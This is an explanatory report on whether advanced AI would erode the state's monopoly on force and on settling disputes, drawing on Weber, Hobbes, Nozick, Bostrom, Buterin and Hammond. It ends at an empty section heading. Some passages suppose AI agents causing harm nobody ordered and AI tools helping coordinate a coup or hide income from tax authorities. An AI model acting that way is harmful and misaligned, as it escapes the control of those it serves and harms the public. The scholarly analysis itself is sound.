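# How advanced AI could affect the state's monopoly on legitimate force and on settling disputes

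## What it means for a state to monopolise force and judgment

The monopoly on legitimate force is a state's successful claim that only it may use physical force in its territory, or permit others to use it. States also claim the right to adjudicate, which means that when two people cannot settle a dispute, a court can impose a judgment that binds them both. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that capable AI systems would weaken both claims by arming individuals, by making private protection and private courts better than public ones, or by acting outside the law on their own. Others expect force to become concentrated in one government or one company. Judging either prediction requires an understanding of what the monopoly consists of and what losing it would look like, which political philosophers had mostly worked out long before computers existed.

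### Weber's definition

The standard definition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defines a state as a human community that successfully "claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". Weber defines the state by its means, physical force, rather than by its purposes, because political bodies have at some time taken on almost every task, and no task has belonged to them alone.

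The state's claim covers everyone inside its territory, including people who never agreed to it, whereas a club has authority only over its members. Whether the claim succeeds depends on actual control. A government in exile may have a strong claim but no monopoly, and a government that controls the capital but not the hills has a partial one. In Weber's usage, force is legitimate when the people ruled consider it rightful, whether or not it is morally justified. He named three grounds on which they might consider it so: long tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. He recognised that people also obey out of fear and in hope of reward, so obedience alone is weak evidence of legitimacy.

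Weber also pointed out that to apply force, a ruler needs officials and soldiers who obey him, and the weapons, buildings and money they work with. A feudal vassal paid for his own equipment and ran the courts on his own land, so his lord had to share power with him. On Weber's account, modern states arose as princes took these resources away from such men, until no official owned the money he paid out or the arms he controlled. Rulers therefore built the monopoly over time, and it still depends on many people obeying orders.

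### Why force and judgment go together

Weber described the monopoly without explaining why anyone should want one, or why courts come with it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had given a reason in the seventeenth century. He argued in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody can rely on his own strength to be safe. Hobbes also wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", so people can't rely on promises to leave one another alone either.

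That argument establishes the need for an enforcer. In the part of *Leviathan* titled *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes goes on to argue that there must be only one. Suppose a king holds power on conditions, and some subjects accuse him of breaking them, which he denies. If no judge stands above both sides, the quarrel goes back to "the Sword", and everyone recovers the right to protect himself. If a judge does stand above them and can enforce a ruling against the king, then that judge is the real sovereign. Hobbes concludes that the same person or body must have both the final say in disputes and the power to enforce it.

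John Locke's *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) reaches a similar conclusion from a less bleak starting point. In Locke's state of nature, meaning life without a common government, a moral law already exists and every person has the right to punish those who break it. But three things are missing. People lack a settled, known law accepted as the common standard, because self-interest biases how they read the moral law in their own cases. They lack an impartial judge, since each person judges his own quarrels. And they often lack the power to carry out a just sentence, because offenders fight back and make punishing them dangerous. The judge and the power are needed together, because a judge who can't enforce his rulings can only give advice, and without a judge the stronger party enforces his own side of the story.

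Locke held that people live in civil society together when they share a law and can appeal to a court with authority to settle their disputes and punish offenders. He concluded that an absolute monarch is still in the state of nature with his subjects, because they cannot appeal against him. Hobbes would have rejected this conclusion. Locke also thought that a government could dissolve even without a rival, if the executive abandoned its work and nobody carried out the laws.

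### From protection firms to a minimal state

Free-market anarchists have long proposed that people could buy law, judges and enforcement, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick took them seriously. The philosopher Eric Mack traces the argument to a long conversation in the late 1960s between Nozick and the economist Murray Rothbard. Rothbard charged that even a minimal state, which only protects people's lives, liberty and property, has to violate rights in order to exist. Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story in which a state arises without violating anyone's rights.

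Nozick's account begins with individuals in Locke's state of nature, who band together for defence and then hire firms that sell protection and settle disputes among their own clients. When clients of two different firms clash, the firms either fight or agree on an outside arbitrator. Membership in a larger firm is worth more, because a client can expect more of the people he meets to be bound by the same procedures, so customers move to the largest firm. Eventually one firm outgrows its competitors in the territory and becomes what Nozick called the dominant protective association. A commentary from Essential Scholars (2023) stresses that customers joined freely and the firms merged freely, so the monopoly emerged without coercion.

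At this stage the dominant association has a monopoly only in fact, and a few independents outside it still enforce their own rights. An independent who punishes one of the association's clients on a hunch may punish an innocent person. The association may therefore forbid, on its clients' behalf, any procedure it considers unreliable or unfair, and punish those who use one. Every other firm or person has the same right in principle, but only the dominant association is strong enough to enforce its own view of which procedures are reliable. The result is what Nozick called an ultraminimal state, which controls the use of force but protects only those who pay.

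The last step is compensation. The association has stopped the independent, who has done nothing wrong, from doing something that only might have harmed somebody, and has left him less able to defend himself. Nozick held that those who benefit from such a ban owe compensation to the person it disadvantages, and that the cheapest way to provide it is to protect independents in their disputes with paying clients. Once the association does this, it protects everyone in the territory, some of them at other people's expense, and it is a minimal state.

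Rothbard attacked each stage of Nozick's sequence in a chapter that appeared as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Billy Christmas, a political philosopher at West Virginia University, is a more sympathetic critic. His draft paper, *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, argues that the weak point is taxing the independents. Nozick cannot justify the tax by saying that their protection is worth the money, because he denied elsewhere that one may charge people for benefits they never asked for. Christmas would instead say that the independents owe a share of the cost because they pose a threat to others, though that claim needs its own defence.

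Christmas also concedes to the anarchists that the market might never produce a dominant firm. Several firms could go on competing under strong shared habits of arbitration, and in that case anyone who tried to impose a monopoly would be the aggressor. Nozick's argument therefore depends on how the market turns out. Where its conditions hold, private protection replaces the old state with a new one, run by the winning firm.

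### Why a monopoly can make force predictable

Christmas explains why even a perfectly honest independent can be a threat by pointing to what other people can reasonably believe about him. A person's surroundings partly determine how much force he is liable to. Christmas compares two identical shop robberies by an unarmed man, one in Chicago and one in rural Oxfordshire. Police in Chicago may justly use more force because robbers there are much more likely to carry guns, even though this robber has done nothing different.

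If nobody has reliable information about anybody else, one man's ambiguous movement can lead his neighbour to take a precaution. The first man cannot tell whether the precaution is the start of an attack, so he has grounds for a stronger one, which in turn gives his neighbour stronger grounds. In the extreme case, everyone is permitted to use pre-emptive force against everyone else, and rights protect nobody. Christmas calls this a "mass forfeiture of rights".

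A body that can credibly make final rulings stops disputes from spiralling. Without one, even an honest person who is independent of the state can always appeal from a ruling to his own judgment, so a dispute with him need never end. Christmas thinks a wrong but final ruling does less damage than waiting for a right one that never comes. The drawback is that a state must have some right to err, so certain unjust rulings will stand and their victims may not overturn them by force.

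In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) makes a plainer version of the case, from the point of view of someone who has to live under the rules. He observes that in a well-functioning state people can foresee official violence and avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. The force comes from a short list of sources, such as a country, a state, a county and a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He grants that the rules may be rotten, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of the harvest. Yudkowsky is defending an international ban on building superhuman AI and distinguishing its lawful enforcement from private attacks on AI companies, but the point about predictability does not depend on that proposal. It also requires less than Hobbes did, since a short list is compatible with a federal system, so long as strangers cannot keep adding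 themselves to the list.

Both arguments depend on how the state actually behaves. Christmas asks whether an unrivalled power might create the uncertainty it is supposed to cure, and answers "Maybe!" A state that uses its force capriciously loses at least some of this justification.

Michael Munger, who teaches politics and economics at Duke University, accepts that coercion is necessary but rejects the state's monopoly on it. In an Econlib article, he proposes that the parties to a contract choose who enforces it, just as they choose the price and delivery date. He thinks Hobbes's solution was more plausible when keeping track of people's identities and reputations cost too much. A reader commented that somebody still has to distinguish the lawful repossession of a car from theft, and that a contract between two parties does not obviously supply that authority. The objection seems right,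 but it shows only a need for shared rules, not for a single state. Whether AI makes Munger's arrangement cheaper belongs with the arguments about private courts.

### Delegated and rival force

None of these writers says the state must do all the policing and judging itself. Weber wrote that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it. Christmas similarly describes the state as the only authoriser of coercion, which means many others can supply it with the state's authorisation.

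Delegated force is force or judgment that private bodies exercise with the state's permission and subject to its courts. A security guard may remove a trespasser because the law lets the owner do so, but he will have to answer to a judge if he breaks the trespasser's arm. Two companies may agree to obey a private arbitrator, and if the loser refuses to pay, the winner asks a state court to enforce the decision. Ordinary self-defence also counts. As Christmas notes, the common law lets people repel an attacker with proportionate force but does not let them go to the attacker the next day to extract compensation. A state could therefore keep its monopoly even if the country had more security guards than police officers and more arbitrations than trials.

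Rival force is force that the state has not permitted and cannot in practice stop. A mugger acts without permission, but he is not a rival as long as the police can usually catch muggers. A gang is a rival if it taxes shopkeepers and settles their quarrels in streets the police will not enter. Such a rival may keep order. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Christmas quotes, remarked that she might feel as safe in a place "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" as people do under many governments.

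A state's monopoly is hard to assess when the state permits something it could not have prevented. For example, a government that cannot disarm a militia may give it official status instead. This is formally delegation, but whether the state actually has authority over the militia depends on whether a court could rule against it and have the ruling obeyed.

### Three tests of erosion

The first test is whether people can use force without the state's permission and expect to go unpunished. More harm or worse weapons do not by themselves end the monopoly. If one person kills a hundred people with a new weapon, but the police still find him and a court still convicts him, the state keeps its monopoly. The state loses it when pursuing offenders becomes hopeless or would take too many resources to attempt, or when a single attack is large enough to break the state's ability to pursue anyone.

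The second concerns courts. Most disputes already end without a judge, many of them because both sides can guess what a judge would do. The number of cases settled privately is therefore weak evidence that the state's monopoly is eroding. A private decision would show erosion if the loser resisted it and no state court would enforce it, but a penalty such as exclusion from a market or the loss of a deposit was enough to make him comply.

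The third test, and the hardest to measure, is whom people think they ought to obey when a private body and the state give conflicting orders. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that trustworthy provision of goods and services is at best necessary for people to believe in a government's right to rule, and never sufficient. Satisfied customers of a security firm have changed suppliers, but that does not show that they think they ought to obey the firm. Better evidence would be people who pay the firm's levies without a contract, or accept its judgment when they lose. Weber's point about staff suggests watching soldiers and officials before customers, since no government can enforce anything once its soldiers and officials take orders from somebody else.

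All three tests need a realistic baseline. Brown (2025) argues in *Legitimacy, Political Obligation, and Rule of Law beyond the Unitary State* that political philosophers often assume a single, fully sovereign state, which does not match how governing institutions work or could work. Real states have always policed some streets badly and never heard about some disputes, so the relevant evidence is change from that baseline. A tyranny can pass all three tests, as Locke's absolute monarchy would.

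### AI agents and open-weight models

The evidence often refers to open-weight models and AI agents. As Yudkowsky describes it, people create an AI model by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system can talk like a person. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse a request or cut off a customer, and a government can order it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that the developer cannot take back. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and takes actions with software or other tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

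Private copies of models and AI agents raise different problems for the impunity test. When someone uses a private copy to do harm, the police still have a human suspect to find, though no company may have a record of what he asked for. When an agent does harm that nobody ordered, there may be no culprit in the usual sense, and the fear of punishment that Hobbes relied on has no obvious effect on software. The law can still reach whoever started the agent, if someone can identify that person.

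## Arguments that AI would put powerful weapons within reach of individuals

Years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several writers warned that states could fail the impunity test, because they thought technology in general was giving individuals destructive power that only armies once had. In their argument, AI is an easily obtained substitute for expertise. Somebody who wants to write an attack program or grow a dangerous virus has so far needed years of training, or colleagues who had it. If an AI model could supply that skill, more people could try.

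### Many attackers and many targets

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) ask how anyone could govern a world in which any person can attack any other from anywhere. Benjamin Wittes edits Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and Gabriella Blum teaches law at Harvard. They begin by arguing that networked computers, biotechnology and robotics spread the means of attack. In a review for computer security specialists, Austin (2015) considers malicious software the clearest case. Writing it takes ordinary programming tools and no controlled materials, the attacker can be anywhere, and victims often cannot identify him. Wittes and Blum expected biotechnology and drones to follow the same pattern. Their invented examples, described in American University's *Book Review*, include a student who makes smallpox in a university laboratory and an assassin's drone that looks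 like a common spider.

The same technologies expose everyone to attack, since people now depend on computer networks to pay, talk and fly. Private companies own much of the infrastructure that an attacker would target, so a government cannot defend it alone, and defence also falls to many parties. Wittes and Blum call the result a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses".

Borders matter less in such a world, which is a problem for the state's monopoly on force because Weber defined it by territory. The book's example is a hacker called OxOmar, who claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israeli citizens online and pledged to destroy Israel. It was unclear whether to treat him as a criminal, a terrorist or a war criminal.

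In the Enlightenment theories behind the liberal state, people give up some liberty to a body that can protect them, and its protection makes the rest of their liberty worth having. If that body can no longer protect them, they have less reason to obey it. Harvard Law School's abstract of the book concludes that such governments "will lose their legitimacy". At the book's launch, Blum said the existence of the nation state was "in peril", according to CIMA's *All Cybersecurity All the Time, Part II*.

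The book's conclusion is milder. According to American University's reviewer, Wittes and Blum still regard the state as the main provider of security, because only states have both the capability to disrupt attacks and an incentive to cooperate against attackers abroad. But they want the state to have greater surveillance powers, which they compare to the patrols Rome put on its roads after bandits began using them. They would also require manufacturers to build safety features into computer, biological and robotic components, much as the law requires airbags in cars, and would set standards of legal liability for software. They argue that more security doesn't always reduce liberty, since airport screening is intrusive but lets people fly safely.

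In this report's terms, this is mostly a forecast of more delegated force, because a company that adds safety features the law requires is not a rival to the state. The weakest step in the argument is the one from failed protection to lost legitimacy. Levi's point that reliable services are at best necessary for legitimacy gives that step some support, but no state has ever prevented every murder, and people have not stopped obeying states for that reason. After an attack, a frightened public may well want more from its government.

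### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of the worry about dispersed weapons in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

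Nuclear weapons are hard to build because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government might close the physics departments, but some of the former students would work out why. It might confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere. Even in his optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

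His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

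- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination when states think their vital security is at stake.
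- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

A state can hold a complete monopoly in Weber's sense and still belong to this semi-anarchic world, because it can uphold the monopoly by convicting murderers after they kill, even if it lacks the preventive policing to stop them beforehand. When one attack can destroy a city, convicting the attacker afterwards does little good, and the prospect of conviction does not deter people who are willing to die.

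An attack that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so it is not hard to imagine such a team. Bostrom regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

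### The arithmetic of attempts and prevention

A short formula shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Let N be the number of people able to do great harm, q the share of them who attempt it in a year, and p the share of attempts that the police stop. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

N × q × (1 − p)

The numbers in the table are invented. The table assumes q is 1 in 100,000 and shows how good the police must be to hold successes at 0.1 a year, or one a decade on average.

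| People able to do great harm (N) | Attempts a year (N × q) | Share of attempts police must stop (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99% |
| 10 million | 100 | 99.9% |

In the top row, there is only one attack every ten years even if the police stop none. In the bottom row, one attack would succeed every year even if the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts. People are equally violent in both rows, and only the number with the means to attack differs.

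Persuading people not to want mass destruction may be a weak alternative to policing. Halving q halves the expected number of successes, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want such destruction, would cut the risk of devastation from such a technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spreads evenly over three to six orders, it makes the difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

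The formula gives an attack that kills a hundred people the same weight as one that kills a million. It also holds q fixed as N grows, although the people who can culture a virus today have mostly spent years in laboratories among colleagues, and nobody knows whether the next ten million people to learn how would be more or less inclined to misuse the skill. A spectacular attack could also raise q by giving others the idea.

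The value of p also depends on N, because a hundred plots a year would strain a police force that could handle one. Police can also learn of a plot from accomplices who talk, and they would lose that advantage if an AI system replaced the accomplices. Attackers often fail even when the police do not intervene, because they make mistakes or because their targets have vaccines and well-maintained computers. Most objections to the argument are claims that one of these omitted factors is large.

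### When both sides improve

Defenders will have AI too, and a fixed p cannot show what happens when attack and defence improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied that case in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it can shift just because both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same. For example, a wall along half a border does little good if an invader can go round it, so a defender who pays for the other half gets much more than twice the protection. Earlier writers had usually treated the balance as fixed for a given era of technology.

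Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them do not. Suppose a system has V flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

A × (V − D) / V

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker has an average of 1.6 zero-days, or flaws that he has found and the defender has not. That average rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. Eventually the defender has found nearly everything, and little remains to exploit.

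Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where attackers break through at weak points until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front densely. They show that the pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: the defender is safe at any point he fully covers; he can cover every point if he invests enough; he leaves gaps the attacker can use if he invests less; and the attack as a whole succeeds if and only if it gets through somewhere.

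Missile defence probably fails to meet the second condition, because interceptors fired in great numbers would get in one another's way. Even without that problem, if each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile and the defender fires one at each, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

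The result is encouraging for software, with qualifications. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would help defenders even early on. But defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. In the model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, whereas many organisations take months to install a fix. The model also groups all defenders together, although a small hospital could stay exposed long after the largest companies were safe. A state could suffer heavy losses while attackers had the advantage, even if defenders eventually gained it.

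Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks and terrorism to later work. Their conditions suggest that biological defence could catch up only if some protection, such as a vaccine or filtered air, reliably stopped infection. That protection would also have to reach nearly everyone before the pathogen did, which is much harder than sending out a software update.

### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

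The argument that AI would arm individuals assumes that would-be attackers' main obstacle is lack of knowledge, which seems wrong for nuclear weapons. The principles have been public for decades, yet Bostrom counts only nine states with a bomb and no private group known to have had one. This is because fissile material is so hard to produce, and an AI model that explained every step of making a bomb would not supply it.

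Software is at the other extreme. Attackers already have computers, so most of what they lack is skill. Biology lies somewhere between, and specialists disagree about where. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes the ambition to build software that takes a list of desired properties and returns a design for a virus, with instructions for making it. He found some experts sceptical of the whole idea and others strongly convinced. Nielsen, who is not a biologist, thinks progress is fast enough that people must take the possibility seriously. Even with a perfect design, an attacker would still have laboratory work to do, and only experiments can measure AI's uplift there, meaning how much better people do with AI than without it.

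If the main obstacle to making a weapon is getting the materials or equipment, a state can guard those without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests background checks on staff in some biological laboratories, licences for amateur work, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of DNA-synthesis machines that anybody can buy. These measures keep N in the formula small. They don't work if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his thought experiment.

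### The price of prevention

Bostrom describes what it might take in that case to prevent nearly every attempt. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing, and if it looked suspicious, an officer would review the recording and could demand an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

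The harm to innocent people would be a bigger drawback than the expense, and the invented numbers in the table give some idea of its scale. If 100 of 10 million capable people plot an attack each year, a detection system that catches 99.9 per cent of plotters and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand would accuse about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

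If he is right, the kind of disaster that Wittes and Blum fear might strengthen the state's hold on its citizens. But part of the case for the state's monopoly on force was that people can foresee official force and avoid it by following known rules. If the police detain someone because software mistook his hobby for a threat, he had no way to foresee or avoid it.

Bostrom acknowledges other dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who think everything they do is recorded might become timid and conventional. Waiting to build the system until a danger appears might be too late, since there could be only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that even this could make oppression more likely. One country that refused to take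 part could also expose all the others to a pandemic weapon, which raises the question of who would compel other states to participate. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would justify these dangers, and he says that his argument supplies one reason among several.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a response called d/acc that doesn't depend on watching everyone. The "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he says people should speed up technology in general but favour kinds that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it in an elite. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) reported as an answer to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he argues that delaying technology generally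 does great harm but that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care.

Buterin gives as models Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived mostly outside the control of lowland states. Both were hard to conquer. He contrasts them with feudal Europe, where castles defended lords but also gave them power over everyone nearby. He wants methods of defence that strengthen ordinary people rather than rulers. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

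Bostrom proposed part of Buterin's idea in 2002, when he argued that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that the protection arrives first. Buterin added a concern about who controls the defence. If his programme worked, more attacks would fail at the target, whoever launched them, and the police would not need to find 99.9 per cent of plotters beforehand.

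Bostrom argues that favouring defence buys time but does not solve the problem of a weapon that keeps its advantage over any defence even when both technologies are mature. An attacker needs only one cheap and devastating weapon that defenders have failed to counter. People lived with smog and acid rain for years before dealing with them, but they might not get a second chance with an engineered plague. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. The tools for finding software flaws that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss help both attackers and defenders, and may help attackers more at low levels of investment.

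Reducing a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could even leave states worse off in conflicts with each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they must then spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that still break out are large. This result may not apply to lone attackers, who do not bargain or deter as states do.

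Bostrom's and Buterin's proposals are more similar than they look. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that Buterin supports two further measures for AI. The first would make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. The second would build into computer hardware a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Courts would have to be able to enforce the liability, and some authority would have to be able to order the pause and be obeyed worldwide.

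## Arguments that private security and private courts would replace public ones

Dispersed weapons would weaken a state by making it bad at protecting people. A state could also lose its role while its police and courts worked about as well as ever, if enough people bought better private services and stopped relying on public ones. The fullest account of how AI could cause this is the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond.

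### Why people might leave public services

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep their word. A company hires staff when that is cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. Hammond builds on Coase to argue that governments exist for similar reasons. The neighbours of a smoky factory could in theory sell it the right to pollute, but thousands of them would have to negotiate, so taxing the smoke is cheaper. If AI greatly lowers the cost of negotiating and of monitoring what people do, governments lose part of their advantage.

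AI would also give people more to protect themselves from. Hammond imagines that everyone has glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could stop caring about privacy, line their homes with lead, or let the state inspect everyone's glasses. They probably wouldn't all agree to leave the glasses off, because each would gain by wearing a pair whatever the others did. He considers this barely a metaphor, since AI can already identify people by how they walk and work out what they type from the sound of the keys.

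Airports handle comparable dangers by searching everyone who enters, and travellers who object can travel another way. Hammond expects more places to work like this, many of them private, because private owners are freer than the police to search and watch people. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets suspects refuse to incriminate themselves, so they could turn down even a perfect lie-detector test. Federal law also forbids employers to compel such tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce that ban once hidden cameras could detect lies.

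Hammond uses taxis as an example of private companies taking over a public function. According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and the ride-hailing apps' ratings and tracking replaced much of the work of a public commission. This is weak evidence that private companies would replace public police and courts, because cities ended up permitting the apps and passengers still call the police if a driver attacks them.

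Hammond also reports a historical counterexample, in which easier monitoring enlarged the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, as railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. Hammond still expects AI to weaken liberal governments on balance, because the law limits what they may monitor and because private companies adopt AI much faster.

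### Hammond's timetable

In his third essay, Hammond works out what would happen if the US government changed little or not at all. He offers this as informed speculation, useful for planning.

| Period | What Hammond expected |
|---|---|
| 2024–27 | Synthetic material fills the internet, AI malware spreads, and open platforms start to shut out bots |
| 2028–31 | AI matches people at most tasks, office jobs disappear, and automated lobbying swamps Congress |
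| 2032–35 | Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, commercial disputes go to AI arbitrators, and tax revenue falls |
| 2036–39 | Neighbourhoods buy drones and run their own camera networks, and many families leave public schools |
| 2040 onwards | Cities become company towns, and few people without private security travel outside them |

The changes in the 2030s would reinforce one another. AI would make lawsuits cheap to prepare, so courts would have to ration their time. Businesses would turn to arbitration, where an AI judge could read terabytes of evidence and decide in an afternoon. Income would shift from wages to capital, and AI accountants would hide it in partnerships too complicated for the tax authority to keep up with. Because policing takes a lot of labour, it would become expensive compared with services that machines provide. Residents who could afford them would then buy cameras that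 recognise known burglars by their walk.

Hammond calls this path techno-feudalism. In *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, Littlejohn has since applied the label to the AI company Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War.

The forecasts about courts, taxes and private policing concern the 2030s, so events up to October 2026 cannot settle them. The forecast about platforms can be tested sooner, though Hammond's first period still has more than a year left to run. In May, the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2026) still described two ways of keeping bots out as "likely to emerge": sites that require users to log in with a verified identity, and biometric or other proof that an account belongs to a unique person. He thought the first would remain vulnerable because a verified user can still act through AI agents, and that the second would need very wide adoption.

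His timetable also depends on the assumption that government will hardly adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* is more sceptical of any such timetable. It argues that nobody can predict how AI and human institutions will affect each other, although researchers can study the effects as they occur.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond later placed this worry in a wider theory with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

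The theory comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or be obeyed. A despotic Leviathan can keep order, but society cannot restrain it. Free countries are in the "narrow corridor" between the two. Staying there takes constant effort, because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one side.

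Hammond's comparison of Switzerland with Afghanistan shows why a weaker state does not necessarily make people freer. Both countries have mountains and strong local loyalties, and Buterin admires Switzerland for being hard to conquer. But in Afghanistan, the same features helped keep the state too weak to stop organised violence, which gave the Taliban an opening to supply order.

Industrialisation is the main precedent for a technology shifting power between the state and its citizens. Factory workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress, so democratic governments conceded social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to both strengthen and weaken the state. It could give officials far greater powers of surveillance, but it could also spread among citizens and private groups faster than governments adopt it, leaving the state unable to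 govern them.

A weakness of the theory is that it counts companies and citizens together as "society". If an AI company became more powerful than the state, the theory would treat this as society gaining power, even if most citizens had less than before. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead proposes a balance among four parties: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems.

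### Visibility, bargains and perfect enforcement

Governments can regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how visible a society is to its government, and Bullock and colleagues predict an arms race over it. AI could help governments analyse payments, messages and camera footage as they arrive. It could also help people create false identities and intricate financial structures, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might generate more activity than any authority could follow. Digital money has already made some activity easier to monitor and some harder. Electronic payments helped shrink black markets in countries like India, while Bitcoin opened new routes for laundering money even though anyone can inspect its record of transactions.

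*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026) distinguishes privacy, the sphere in which individuals are protected from full view, from opacity, which is how much the state doesn't see in practice. AI could remove most of a society's opacity even if its privacy law stayed the same.

Easier private bargaining would also reduce the need for the state. AI agents could gather information, negotiate and check compliance for their users, so neighbours or companies could settle matters that now call for blanket regulation. Bullock and colleagues add that the same tools could help someone coordinate a coup without many of the participants knowing what they were part of.

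Monitoring could also become so cheap that the state punishes every minor offence. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and police officers decide when to object. Software makes each instance visible, so the regulator demanded a level of obedience that people would find draconian if it applied to them. Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in strict enforcement, because it exposes badly written laws and gives legislators a reason to change them. Until they do, citizens could predict when the state will use force, as Yudkowsky wants, and still find it oppressive.

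### Three changes inside government

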